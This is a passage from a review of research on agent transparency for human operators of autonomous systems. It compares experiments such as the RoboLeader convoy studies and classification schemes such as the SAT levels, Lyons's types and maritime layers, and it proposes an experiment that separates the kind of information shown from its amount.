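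| Tatasciore and colleagues | Whether the advice was right | One of two labels | No overall effect |

In the two experiments where decisions improved, operators saw a specific doubt that they could compare with other information, such as messages about the mission. The confidence label indicated that a mistake was more likely than usual, but not whether to check the fuel, the route or the weather. In the squad-robot experiment, the doubts were specific, but participants had no recommendation to accept or refuse, so there was no decision to improve. A plausible reading of all four results is that uncertainty information helps when it identifies something the operator can check and then act on.

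The experiments differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a hypothesis. Tatasciore and colleagues gave feedback after every mission, so their participants could learn how the Recommender behaved with or without labels. Their participants also had only one task, while people in the experiments where graded alarms ("ok", "potentially too high", "too high") outperformed simple ones had another task to do at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with less time to check advice may depend more on a quick indication of its reliability.

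The form of the display probably matters less for accuracy than for usability. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether blue or orange dots were in the majority, with an aid that expressed its certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage. None of the three formats improved their use of the aid. Usability held steady when uncertainty was added to the first IMPACT screen but seemed to fall when it was added to the second. Bhaskara suspects that differences between the interfaces explain such conflicting results. The second screen already had forecasts on it, so students may have disliked the crowding, the faded symbols or being shown uncertainty at all.

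## Experiments that vary amount and kind separately

Varying the amount of information while holding the level constant can help show whether the level itself matters. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) reported two experiments with the convoy-planning agent RoboLeader that come close to this. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes them as varying "the amount of reasoning" within Level 2.

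### A reason and its age

In each experiment, 60 people directed a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated town. RoboLeader recommended a route change 18 times over three half-hour missions, and six of those recommendations were wrong. Messages from a commander indicated whether a hazard on the route was real or had cleared, so participants could catch every mistake without the agent's help. But they also had to find threats in the camera feeds and answer questions about what they had driven past, which kept them busy.

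In the first experiment, one group of 20 saw only the recommendation. Another group also saw the reason, as in "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" (improvised bomb). The last group saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the report.

| Message | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice refused (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Decision time | Trust (12 to 84) |
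|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 7.6 s | 58.6 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 7.5 s | 54.4 |
| Reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 8.1 s | 61.6 |

Showing the reason cut the number of wrong recommendations that people accepted by about two thirds (*p* = .001), and adding the age undid most of that improvement (*p* = .016). People correctly rejected roughly 46 per cent of wrong recommendations with neither detail, 81 per cent with the reason, and 56 per cent with both. The group that made the best decisions gave the lowest trust ratings, so a designer who relied on the ratings would have picked the wrong message.

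Wright and colleagues conclude that misuse was nearly as common with the fullest message as with no reason, but they did not test that comparison directly. The averages they report differ by 0.6 errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.9 to 2.1. The fullest message may therefore have been no help, or it may have kept a good part of the benefit.

Wright and colleagues had predicted that performance would rise and then fall, on the theory that people do best with a moderate load. But they also expected the difference in reading time to be negligible. For amount alone to explain the results, performance would have to improve sharply with four extra words and then drop back with one more number.

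Other measures are also evidence against overload. The group that saw the age reported no more workload than the others and found as many threats. They did better than the reason-only group on questions about their surroundings. They also reported less time pressure and frustration, although neither difference met Wright and colleagues' strict threshold for the separate parts of the workload questionnaire. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants neglected the route decisions and gave their attention to other tasks.

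The reason helped even though it contained hardly any new facts. Every participant, including those in the no-reason group, had a map with an icon for the hazard on the planned route. The message added that the agent had acted on the hazard. This addition fits the rule implied by the 2014 account of IMPACT, in which a fact becomes Level 2 once the display connects it to the agent's choice. The result is some of the best evidence that the connection itself can help, though the wording may also have helped by repeating the hazard in plain text, next to the decision, for people who had not looked at the map.

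### Why the second experiment came out differently

In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map also showed hazards on the route that RoboLeader proposed, so the messages were longer. A typical message listed a potential bomb, a potential sniper and dense fog, and marked how heavily the agent had weighed each of them (high, medium or low). The fullest version also gave the age of each item.

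| Message | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice refused (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Decision time | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 10.9 s | 51.0 |
| Reasons and weights | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 12.5 s | 51.8 |
| Reasons, weights and ages | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 12.5 s | 52.0 |

The three groups hardly differed in their decisions or their trust. With the fuller map, people given no reasons now accepted only one wrong recommendation in six, but they also refused almost a third of the right ones, so the low rate of wrong acceptances doesn't show that the map had solved the problem. The measures of sensitivity and bias that Chan used help interpret these rates. The values below are rough because they are calculated from group averages.

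| Message | Experiment 1: *d′* | Experiment 1: *c* | Experiment 2: *d′* | Experiment 2: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.4 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Reason | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Reason and age | 1.7 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Without reasons, people were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both experiments (*d′* of 1.4 and 1.5). The fuller map mainly made them more willing to reject advice. Wright and colleagues suggest this happened because participants now had two pieces of information about the proposed route and one about the original, which gave them more grounds to reject the change than to accept it. They also call the drop in wrong acceptances strong evidence that knowing the surroundings reduces complacency, but the *d′* values do not support that claim.

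Participants refused 31 per cent of correct recommendations, so there was room for improvement, but giving reasons did not help. The longer messages may have been harder to use, because participants had to combine three hazards and three weights and then compare the result with the commander's messages. Or the icons for both routes may have let people work out the agent's reasons on their own. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the map, the number of hazards and the weights all changed together.

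The reason helped reliably more in the first experiment than in the second. It prevented 2.1 wrong acceptances per person in the first and 0.1 in the second, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 3.3. The harm from adding the age was 1.5 errors in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second, but that difference is too small to distinguish from chance with groups of 20. Wright and colleagues suggest both that the ages encouraged complacency again in the second experiment and that a fuller map may reduce the harm. The data are too weak to support either conclusion, and the group with ages made slightly more correct decisions than the other two.

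### More reasoning, or a doubt about the data?

Wright and colleagues are inconsistent about what kind of information the age is. When they describe each experiment, they write that the age conveyed no uncertainty and that they included it to make participants evaluate the quality of the information. But when they compare the experiments, they call it "uncertainty information".

A report's age should count as part of the agent's reasoning only if the agent used it. If RoboLeader gives old reports less weight, their age helps to explain its choice. If it ignores age, the age is just a fact about the data, which an operator might use as an argument against the recommendation. The sample message from the second experiment fits both possibilities. It listed a one-hour-old bomb report with a high weight, a two-hour-old sniper report with a medium weight, and a four-hour-old fog report with a low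 weight. An operator could infer that the agent discounts old reports, or that it considers bombs worse than fog.

An operator who takes the age as a sign of data quality must still work out how much it matters for each hazard. Suppose fog has an even chance of lifting in any two-hour period. A one-hour-old report of fog then has a 71 per cent chance of still being true, and a four-hour-old report has a 25 per cent chance. A buried bomb stays where it is until someone removes it, so a four-hour-old report of a bomb is nearly as reliable as a new one. An operator who sees a "4" should therefore doubt a detour around fog but accept one around a bomb. Participants knew what the number referred to, but nobody had told them how to use it, which Wright and colleagues list as a limitation.

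The fullest message probably did harm because it left participants to work out a step of the reasoning. This could be tested by showing one group "4 hours" and another "Report is four hours old, so the fog may have lifted". The second, longer message should do more harm if the problem is the amount of text and less if the problem is ambiguity.

Whichever is right, the experiments make it hard to talk about a single effect of Level 2. Wright and colleagues assigned both the reason and its age to that level, and in the first experiment the two additions shifted decisions in opposite directions.

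### Displays that do not stack

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, dropped the cumulative design. Each of six groups of 30 people saw a single visual explanation, so a group with a Level 3 display did not also see the Level 1 and Level 2 displays. The participants played an online game in which they defended cities from missiles, some of which were going to miss. In some sessions an agent aimed for them, making the right decision 80 per cent of the time.

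The design pairs each of the three levels with two types of explanation. A prescriptive explanation guides the player towards a particular choice, and a descriptive one gives the player information to use in deciding. The table shows how much players' scores changed, compared with playing without any help, in the sessions with an explanation but no aiming agent. The score combines the share of threatening missiles that players hit with the share of their hits that were on threatening missiles.

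| Level and type | What the display showed | Change in score | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, prescriptive | Red shapes on threats, green on the rest | −0.04 | 3.25 |
| Level 1, descriptive | Numbers ranking the targets | +0.05 | 3.72 |
| Level 2, prescriptive | Squares, larger for more urgent targets | +0.04 | 4.27 |
| Level 2, descriptive | The missiles' paths | +0.04 | 4.75 |
| Level 3, prescriptive | The order in which the agent would aim | −0.08 | 4.05 |
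| Level 3, descriptive | A graph of the team's performance | +0.01 | 4.30 |

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that Level 1 explanations led to better performance and Level 2 explanations to more trust. The claim about trust fits these figures, but the claim about performance does not. The figures for the two Level 1 displays nearly cancel out, averaging +0.005, against +0.04 for Level 2 and −0.035 for Level 3. Descriptive displays average +0.03 and prescriptive ones −0.03, which agrees with the researchers' conclusion that descriptive explanations worked better, although they state the opposite at the start of their discussion section. They compare the six groups with one another but report no overall test of level, of type, or of whether the effect of one depends on the other.

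Which level does better depends on how the displays are labeled. Under the 2014 definitions, the order in which an agent will aim is a plan, which makes it Level 1, and a missile's predicted path is a projection, which is closer to Level 3. If those two displays swap levels, Level 1 averages −0.02 and Level 3 averages +0.025, so Level 3 now comes out ahead even though the player data are the same.

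A larger problem is that each combination of level and type had only one display. If the squares helped, that could be because they gave reasons, because they were prescriptive, or because big squares are easy to see. Separating these explanations would require several different displays for each combination. The experiment also did not equalise the amount of information, since the number of paths grows with the number of missiles while the performance graph remains a single object. With the aiming agent switched off, the displays were aids for a player aiming alone, not explanations of what an agent was doing. For the sessions with the agent switched on, the paper's results and discussion contradict each other about which displays raised trust and reliance, so those sessions are hard to use as evidence.

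The experiment is still a useful precedent. It shows that researchers can give people the content of a higher level without that of the lower ones, and that the results then need not rise with each level.

### What reviews can recover

If single experiments can't separate level from amount, combining many of them might help, but van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine their 17 studies statistically because some gave full results and others almost none. The studies also measured the same things in different ways. In one, a test of operators' knowledge showed that transparency improved situation awareness, while the operators' own ratings showed no change.

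The review could compare the direction of effects across types of task. When people responded to an agent's proposals, transparency tended to improve their decisions without adding workload. When they supervised an agent and could step in, the results also tended to show a benefit. When they only monitored it, there was no clear pattern. These findings can help someone decide whether to make an agent more transparent, but not which information to add.

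The choice of studies also affects a review's conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that no study in their review found a decline in decision accuracy. But they excluded technical reports, including one in which Wright and colleagues found that adding the information's age removed most of the benefit of giving a reason. Two earlier reviews offer little independent support, since they each covered five experiments and shared two of them.

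Better reporting would allow a meta-analysis, which averages the effects from many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. But the average would depend on what researchers had put under each label. Suppose adding forecasts improves correct rejection by 2 points, adding uncertainty improves it by 10, and experimenters call both "Level 3". The average would be 6 with equal numbers of each kind of study, and 8 with three uncertainty studies for every forecast study. More studies would make the average more precise, but it still would not describe the effect of either addition.

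There is one thing that a collection of studies could do and a single cumulative experiment cannot. The algebra of the confound leaves level and amount inseparable when every study uses the same screens, but real studies use different ones. Let *b* be the effect of forecasts as a kind of information, *c* the effect of each extra item, and *n* the number of items that a particular study added:

gain = *b* + *cn*

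If three otherwise similar studies added 2, 4 and 6 items of forecast and found gains of 5, 7 and 9 points, then each item adds 1 point and forecasts as such add 3. A reviewer would have to count the items on every screen and sort the conditions by their contents, ignoring the level labels. The studies would also need to be alike in other ways, but they differ, with sample sizes alone ranging from 10 to 176. A study with more items on the screen may also have had a harder task or more experienced operators, in which case the estimated effect of the items would include the effects of those differences.

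Participants' lack of experience is a concern, because 12 of the 17 studies used people with no expertise in the task. In a later experiment, 34 navigators supervised an autonomous system for avoiding collisions at sea, using displays built from layers of information about the system's reasoning. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that collects van de Merwe and colleagues' articles, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. These effects in professionals are reassuring, but attributing them to a particular layer would require comparing two displays that differ only in that layer. The research also examined complexity, but this doesn't isolate the effect of amount. A busier sea puts more ships on every display without adding a new kind of information, and it also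 makes the navigator's job harder.

### A design that would separate the effects

A better experiment would include the display that cumulative designs leave out, Levels 1+3, and match it with Levels 1+2 for the number of items and the time they take to read. It would also need a display that adds the same amount of material to Level 1 without adding content. Suppose that each level and the filler contribute four items, and that five groups of operators get these invented scores:

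| Display | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4 | 70 |
| Level 1 + filler | 8 | 68 |
| Levels 1+2 | 8 | 80 |
| Levels 1+3 | 8 | 74 |
| Levels 1+2+3 | 12 | 82 |

Each comparison then answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filler against Level 1 | The cost of four more items to read | −2 |
| Levels 1+2 against filler | What reasons add at the same amount | 12 |
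| Levels 1+3 against filler | What forecasts add at the same amount | 6 |
| Levels 1+2 against Levels 1+3 | Reasons against forecasts, amount held equal | 6 |
| Gain from forecasts with reasons (2), less the gain without them (4) | Whether reasons and forecasts duplicate or reinforce each other | −2 |

A cumulative experiment would have found a gain of 10 points from adding reasons and another 2 from then adding forecasts, which would have made forecasts look nearly worthless. Here, forecasts add 6 points for someone who isn't shown the reasons.

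Reading the −2 in the last row as duplication is correct only if the third set of four items burdens the operator as much as the second set did. On a crowded screen, it could be a greater burden. A sixth display, Levels 1+2 with filler, would check this because it has 12 items, like the fullest display. If it scored 78, forecasts would add 4 points for people who already had reasons, so there would be some duplication. If it scored 76, forecasts would add 6 points, the same as they add without reasons, and crowding would account for the whole shortfall.

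Filler is hard to choose because it may itself affect decisions. Irrelevant material, such as a vehicle's serial number, may distract people or make them look for a meaning it doesn't have. It may also make the agent seem more thorough, as in the research on empty explanations that the National Academies cite. Repeating Level 1 facts in other words avoids the search for meaning, but in the first RoboLeader experiment a message that mostly repeated the map greatly improved decisions. The filler would have to repeat the fact without connecting it to the recommendation. For example, one screen could show "Fog reported at the bridge" in its weather panel and "Reroute recommended" in another window, and the matching Level 2 screen could show "Reroute recommended because of fog at the bridge". The facts and the length are almost the same, so a difference in decisions would come mainly from the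 word "because" and from having the two facts in one place.

Filler also controls for only one meaning of "amount", the burden of having more to read. Testing whether operators benefit from more relevant information of any kind would require a display with four additional Level 1 facts that bear on the decision, such as the state of the vehicles' tyres before a muddy crossing. If operators did as well with those facts as with four reasons, the benefit would not be specific to Level 2.

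Messages with the same number of items can also differ in the effort they require. The age in the RoboLeader message was a single short item, yet it seems to have caused more trouble than the reason did. It is better to match messages on reading time, provided that experimenters measure it beforehand with people who have no decision to make. During the task, operators may spend longer on a forecast because it prompts them to compare the plans, so trimming the forecast to equalize the times would remove the benefit under study. Effort also varies between people. In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants who were good at mentally rotating objects made better route decisions than the others when they saw the reason, but not with the other two messages. That difference came from splitting groups of 20 in half, so it may not replicate.

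The experiment would have to be large. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the number of wrong recommendations people accepted typically differed from their group's average by about two. With that much variation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one error in six requires around 63 people per display, or 315 for the five displays. Detecting a difference of half an error requires about 250 per display. Testing whether reasons and forecasts duplicate each other requires twice as many people for an effect of the same size, because that comparison combines the noise of four groups. Letting each person use every display would reduce the numbers, but the effects of one display would carry over to the next.

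Finally, the contents of Levels 2 and 3 have to be separable. If the forecasts reveal the agent's reason, comparing Levels 1+3 with Levels 1+2 only compares two ways of showing reasons. The experiment is therefore easiest to run with an agent that follows fixed rules, like the drone that avoids no-fly zones, but the results might not apply to agents that choose by comparing forecasts. For those agents, the experimenter would have to limit Level 3 to the chosen option and ask people questions to check that they could not work out the reason from it.

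## Proposed revisions of the levels

Researchers have proposed several other ways to classify the information an agent shows its operator, but hardly any were meant to separate reasons from forecasts. The 2018 revision of the SAT model was a response to more capable agents. Lyons's categories predate the SAT model by a year. Other researchers wanted to decide what to put on a ship's radar screen, or when to give an operator an explanation. These schemes still remove some of the ambiguities, but others remain under different names.

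### Loops between goals, reasons and forecasts

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* introduced the Dynamic SAT model because the 2014 version might not suit complex military environments, where plans keep changing and the operator and agent share decisions. The new model has three components. Goals and Actions covers the agent's current goal, status, plan and action. Reasoning covers the rationale for the current plan, and Projections covers expected outcomes and the agent's limitations. Feed-forward loops run from the plan to its expected results, and feedback loops run from the results to later plans.

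In the paper's example, an autonomous vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign, and it decides to go to the tree first. This choice changes its projections to include reaching the tree and exclude reaching the sign. It also narrows the vehicle's reasoning to the constraints and affordances that matter for getting to the tree. If the vehicle meets an obstruction on the way, it adds the obstruction to its reasoning and revises its projected outcome. All of these steps are feed-forward.

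The feedback steps begin once the vehicle has reached the tree and turns towards the sign. Its earlier predictions and what happened on the first trip give it a reason to avoid the obstruction (Projections to Reasoning). That reason leads it to choose a different route (Reasoning to Goals and Actions). It expects to reach the sign but gets stuck in a mud puddle. Because its state no longer matches its projection, it plans again (Projections to Goals and Actions), now with the goal of getting out of the mud. The feed-forward loop then starts over.

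The loops explain an oddity in the 2014 lists, which put the history of past performance in both Level 2 and Level 3. In the new model, this history starts in Projections because it is one of the agent's limitations, and feedback then makes it part of the agent's reasoning. However, this does not settle which component an experimenter should choose for a line of text such as "crossed mud in nine of ten attempts".

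The paper gives no rule for assigning displayed information to a level, and its own example is hard to classify. The obstruction appears as part of the vehicle's reasoning, although whatever the squad robot detects counts as Level 1 on that robot's display. The order of the loops also doesn't suit agents that choose by comparing forecasts. In the example, the vehicle picks the tree and then projects the outcome. If it had picked the tree because it expected to get there sooner, it would have needed forecasts for both destinations before it had a plan. The feedback loop comes closest to covering this case, but in the example it carries lessons from a completed trip. No published critic appears to have raised either point.

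The Dynamic SAT model also makes transparency two-way, which could supply part of the missing rule. The operator has what the paper calls a "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions. If an agent has planned around constraints x, y and z, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that z no longer matters, the operator can tell the agent to ignore z. An experimenter could use the same controls to test whether a piece of information was a reason for the agent's decision. If deleting the fog report makes the robot go back to the road, fog was a reason for the detour. If changing the road's predicted travel time has the same effect, the forecast was a reason too. The test would miss a reason if another was enough to produce the same decision, since a robot avoiding both fog and a sniper would keep to its detour when the fog report disappeared. It would also confirm that some forecasts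 are reasons, so it would identify the overlap between Levels 2 and 3 without removing it.

Other work on two-way transparency moves further from the levels. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* defines it as the ability of both humans and AI agents to access the information they need, understand its meaning and project its implications. These three abilities resemble Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, applied to whoever receives the information. This definition bases transparency on what the recipient understands, whereas the 2014 definition made it a quality of the interface.

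In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that the Dynamic SAT model does not explain that transparency works by activating the teammates' shared mental models. They propose a cycle in which each teammate, human or machine, uses a mental model to guide its actions and revises the model based on what it finds. The team as a whole has a similar cycle. Their framework describes how awareness develops over time, so it doesn't provide categories for classifying individual interface elements, such as an icon or a sentence.

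### Uncertainty as an attribute

If an agent can be unsure of anything it displays, uncertainty could be treated as an attribute of each item rather than as a separate kind of item. "Hazard at the bridge" would stay in Level 1 whether its icon was sharp to show certainty or faded to show doubt. This is the most direct fix available, although nobody appears to have published it as a formal amendment to the SAT model.

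The Army's experimenters had already partly made this revision when they marked uncertainty on the squad robot's Level 1 hazard icons. The 2018 paper describes these markings as showing the robot's uncertainty "of the information it is presenting", a phrase that covers uncertainty about the present as well as the future.

Endsley (2023) goes further in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, calling for AI systems to show what they perceive, how they interpret it and what they project, along with the source and reliability of the information and their confidence in their assessments. Endsley lists how recent information is and whether other data conflict with it among the cues people use to judge it. On this view, the "1 hour" in RoboLeader's fog message is an attribute of the fog report, so an experimenter would no longer have to decide whether it was extra reasoning or a sign of the agent's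 uncertainty.

Forecasts are harder to classify. "70 per cent chance of arriving on time" could be a forecast that the robot will arrive on time, made with 70 per cent confidence, or a forecast whose content is a probability. The probability is better treated as content, because removing it can reverse the forecast. If the robot has a 30 per cent chance of arriving on time, removing the number leaves "will arrive on time", which is the less likely outcome. The hazard icon, by contrast, still marks the robot's estimate of the hazard's location when the faded ring showing uncertainty is removed.

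A probability can still have its own attribute, such as a standard error. A robot that has arrived on time in 7 of 10 similar trips and one that has done so in 700 of 1,000 could both display a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time. The standard error is about 14 percentage points for the first robot and 1.4 for the second, so an operator has much better grounds for relying on the second robot's estimate.

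This matters for conditions that are supposed to show forecasts without uncertainty. If "projected success" in the follow-up IMPACT experiment meant a probability of success, the middle display already expressed some uncertainty, and the last display only expressed more.

Treating uncertainty as an attribute of each level does not clarify the boundaries between the three levels, and it increases the number of possible displays. Level 1 is always shown, with or without uncertainty information, while Levels 2 and 3 can each be absent, shown without it or shown with it. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 displays, compared with eight when uncertainty is a single addition that an experimenter switches on or off.

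### Categories without ranks

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) sorts information into six types without ranking them. The first four cover what a robot conveys about itself and its surroundings, and the last two cover what it conveys about its understanding of the people it works with.

| Type | What the operator learns | Example, mostly from Lyons |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Why people built the robot and how it treats people | It may override an order in some circumstances |
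| Task | Its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors | It is checking a victim for signs of life |
| Analysis | How it reaches its decisions | It combines satellite images with ground sensors |
| Environment | Terrain, weather, threats and time limits | There is hostile activity in the area |
| Teamwork | Who does which task, and how independently the robot is acting | The robot searches and the human calls for help |
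| Human state | What the robot senses about the operator | The operator is overloaded |

Lyons's scheme predates the SAT model but avoids two of its ambiguities. It separates the two meanings of "purpose", putting the design purpose under intention and the current goal under task. It also puts fog under environment, whether or not the fog affects the route. Because the types have no order, they don't suggest a cumulative experiment, and a researcher could show environment information with or without analysis.

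The types overlap in other places. Lyons mentions a robot whose sensors are worse at detecting signs of life in mountains, and another whose sensors are less effective at high altitude. These are the same kind of limitation, but Lyons puts the first under task and the second under environment. Reasons are also spread across the types. When a rescue robot hovers in one spot for a long time, the operator understands why after learning that it is checking for signs of life. Here a task goal explains an action, much as a Level 1 goal can in the SAT model.

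Lyons uses "analysis" to mean the general principles behind the robot's decisions, which a user could learn in advance. Bhaskara's summary adds the rationale for particular actions and recommendations. A reason such as "avoiding fog" would belong to analysis under Bhaskara's reading, but under Lyons's description it fits task or environment at least as well.

The scheme also has no type for forecasts. The nearest match is the part of the task type that covers the robot's reliability in a given setting. Anyone using Lyons's types to find out what forecasts add would first have to create a seventh type or split the task type.

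### Layers that start from the decision

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues analysed what a person supervising a self-steering ship might need to know. Showing all of it at once would probably overwhelm that person, but the analysis did not indicate what to show first (*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, 2023).

Van de Merwe and colleagues began with a simple model of information processing in four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They left out the final stage, in which the system only executes its decision. They then worked backwards from the decision, because a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the ship can avoid a collision at all. The SAT levels, by contrast, begin with the agent's current state and goals, and a designer who followed the processing model in order would begin with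 the ship's sensors.

Their first layer shows the ship's decision. In one example, it draws the planned track for the next three six-minute steps, with a 12-degree turn to starboard and the letters "GW" for "give way". The second layer adds the analysis, marking a ship on a collision course in red and another that matters during the manoeuvre in orange, and showing where the supervised ship has room to move. The third layer adds the input data, including an identifier for every detected ship and sensor status. In a presentation on the same work, Van de Merwe (2023) gives the stages plainer names, including "detected objects", "risk picture" and "planned actions".

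These layers separate plans from reasons more clearly than the 2014 lists do, since a plan is the output of the analysis. They also separate the detection of an object from its effect on the decision. The boundary is still imperfect, because labels for ship type and encounter type appear in the second layer for relevant ships and in the third layer for the others. A label can therefore change layers when the system decides that a ship has become relevant, much as fuel changes level in the 2014 account of IMPACT.

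Forecasts and reasons share the second layer. One ship is shown in red because the system predicts that the two ships will pass too close to each other, and this prediction is the reason for the turn. For an agent like this, combining forecasts and reasons is more accurate than assigning the prediction to Level 2 or Level 3. But a researcher who uses the layers can no longer study what forecasts contribute separately from reasons. The displays are also cumulative, so the one with the input data is the most crowded.

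The layers came from workshops with working navigators, which makes them more credible as a guide to what supervisors want. In the review of the final designs, two navigators with an average of 12 years' experience described aloud what they thought the system would do in five traffic situations. Such a review can reveal confusing symbols, but it can't establish that the layers are in the right order.

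Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) later tested transparency layers for ships in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* and found that participants preferred the layers that supported projection. But adding layers did not improve perception, comprehension and projection uniformly, and participants tended towards passive decision-making. Their preference gives some reason to keep forecasts identifiable in a scheme, though people may prefer a display without making better decisions with it.

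### Before, during or after the mission

The SAT levels classify information by its content, and the National Academies also divide it by when the operator needs it. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the AI system is doing. Explainability covers the logic or factors behind something the system has already done or recommended. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) similarly treats transparency as current and prospective, and explanation as mainly retrospective.

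A real-time display supports a decision the operator has to make now, while an explanation improves the operator's mental model, or general understanding of how the system works, and may not help until a later mission. The National Academies expect operators to rely mostly on the display when they have no time to study explanations. Early expert systems printed a trace of the rules they had applied, and other researchers have called such long accounts "soliloquies".

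This distinction could reduce how much Level 2 has to cover, but it leaves unclear what belongs there. The National Academies say a transparent display should make the system's reasons and logic understandable, so reasons count as both transparency and explanation. According to a footnote, an explanation can accompany or precede a recommendation, provided that the system has already made its decision. By that standard, "because of fog" beside a recommended route is both an explanation and part of the real-time display.

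According to the National Academies, Miller argued in 2021 that operators in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system as it works. Transparency would therefore have to come before the mission, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings and reviews. Lyons had similarly suggested using training to teach people a robot's purpose and methods.

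Briefings work best for information that stays the same. An instructor can explain before a mission that the robot leaves the road when visibility is poor, but can't brief the operator on fog that forms an hour later. An operator who knows the rule and sees fog on the map needs only this Level 1 information from the screen to work out why the robot is taking a detour. Part of Level 2 would then be in the briefing instead of on the screen, and an experimenter who looked only at the screen would miss it.

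Endsley and others reply that AI systems increasingly learn, so what operators know about them goes out of date. The simplified agent, for example, recommended Plan B because it weighted time at 0.6 and fuel at 0.4. If it learns after the briefing to weight them at 0.8 and 0.2, Plan A scores 7.4 and Plan B 6.6, so it recommends Plan A. An operator who relied on the briefing would think the agent had made a mistake. A real-time display of the weights would prevent this, but it would give the operator more to read.

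The amount of information that can safely move from the display to a briefing depends mainly on how quickly the agent changes. A briefing can cover a fixed rule about no-fly zones, but it is poorly suited to weights that the agent adjusts during a mission. The National Academies treat the choice between briefing and display as an open research question, along with whether displays should give information continuously, in sequence or on request.

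The order in which people see information may also affect their decisions. The 2018 paper cites a 1997 flight-planning experiment by Smith, McCoy and Layton. In that experiment, 36 per cent of the people who saw a system's poor recommendation before exploring the options themselves chose it. This figure does not measure the effect of order without the corresponding figure for people who explored first, but it is a reason to record the order.

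Endsley also distinguishes three kinds of awareness that a human-AI team needs. Taskwork awareness concerns the world and the systems involved in the task, agent awareness concerns the AI, and teamwork awareness concerns how the human and the AI coordinate. This division, made for human-AI teams in general, helps classify information about the weather. For example, a fog bank belongs to taskwork awareness, while the robot's response to it belongs to agent awareness.

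Agents built on language models make some of these problems more pressing. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) rank agents from L0 to L5 by their abilities. Language models first appear at L3, with memory and reflection. Agents at L4 also learn autonomously, so a briefing about one would be especially likely to go out of date. The ranking does not revise the levels of transparency. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley writes that fluent answers can hide the source and age of their information and can combine reliable and unreliable material in one confident statement. Such answers do not show the attributes that a faded icon or a time stamp would.

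### Four items under seven schemes

The table applies each scheme's definitions and examples to four things that the supply robot might display.

| Scheme | Planned route | "Avoiding fog" | "70% chance of arriving on time" | Doubtful hazard location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT model, 2014 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Location in Level 1, doubt in Level 3 in some displays |
| Dynamic SAT model | Goals and Actions | Reasoning | Projections | Probably Reasoning, with no clear place for the doubt |
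| Uncertainty as an attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 1, marked as doubtful |
| Lyons | Task | Task, environment or analysis | Task | Environment |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | Decision | Analysis | Probably analysis | Input data |
| Display or explanation | Display | Either | Display | Display |
| Endsley's kinds of awareness | Agent | Agent | Agent | Taskwork, with low confidence |

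The planned route is easy to classify in every scheme. "Avoiding fog" is harder because it combines two claims, that there is fog on the road and that the robot has left the road because of it. Splitting them removes some of the disagreement. The first claim is a fact about the surroundings (Level 1, environment, input data or taskwork, depending on the scheme). The second connects that fact to the robot's choice (Level 2, analysis or agent awareness), though under Lyons's scheme it could still be task information.

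Rewording the levels does not settle where forecasts belong. The SAT model and its revisions give forecasts their own category, Lyons puts them with the robot's capabilities, and the ship layers put them with the agent's analysis. If one group in an experiment sees "Avoiding fog" and another also sees "70% chance of arriving on time", the second group has a higher level of transparency under the SAT model, but more information from the same layer under the ship layers. Depending on the scheme, a reviewer could count the same result as evidence about the kind of information or about its amount.

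The schemes differ mainly in how they treat the robot's uncertainty about the hazard's location. Most of them group the location with other facts about the present, but only the attribute scheme and Endsley's list provide a clear way to record that uncertainty.

### Listing what each display showed

Researchers can leave these disagreements unsettled and report every item that each condition displayed, in its exact words or with a picture, so that readers can group the items as they wish. The 2018 paper nearly does this for the squad robot by numbering the elements on the screen and stating which ones each condition included. This detail lets readers spot a probable error, since the robot's location and its goal both have the number 12. The conditions were cumulative, so a list of their contents can't separate the effects of different items, and the paper goes too far in suggesting that the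 detail makes it possible to specify which information helps most.

A list for an invented experiment with three displays, A, B and C, might look like this:

| Item on the screen | Present or future | Connected to the choice of route? | Doubt shown | Displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed line across the field | Future | It is the choice | None | A, B, C |
| Hazard icon at the bridge | Present | No | Faded ring in C only | A, B, C |
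| "Avoiding fog" | Present | Yes | None | B, C |
| "70% chance of arriving on time" | Future | No, as there is no figure for the road | The percentage | C |

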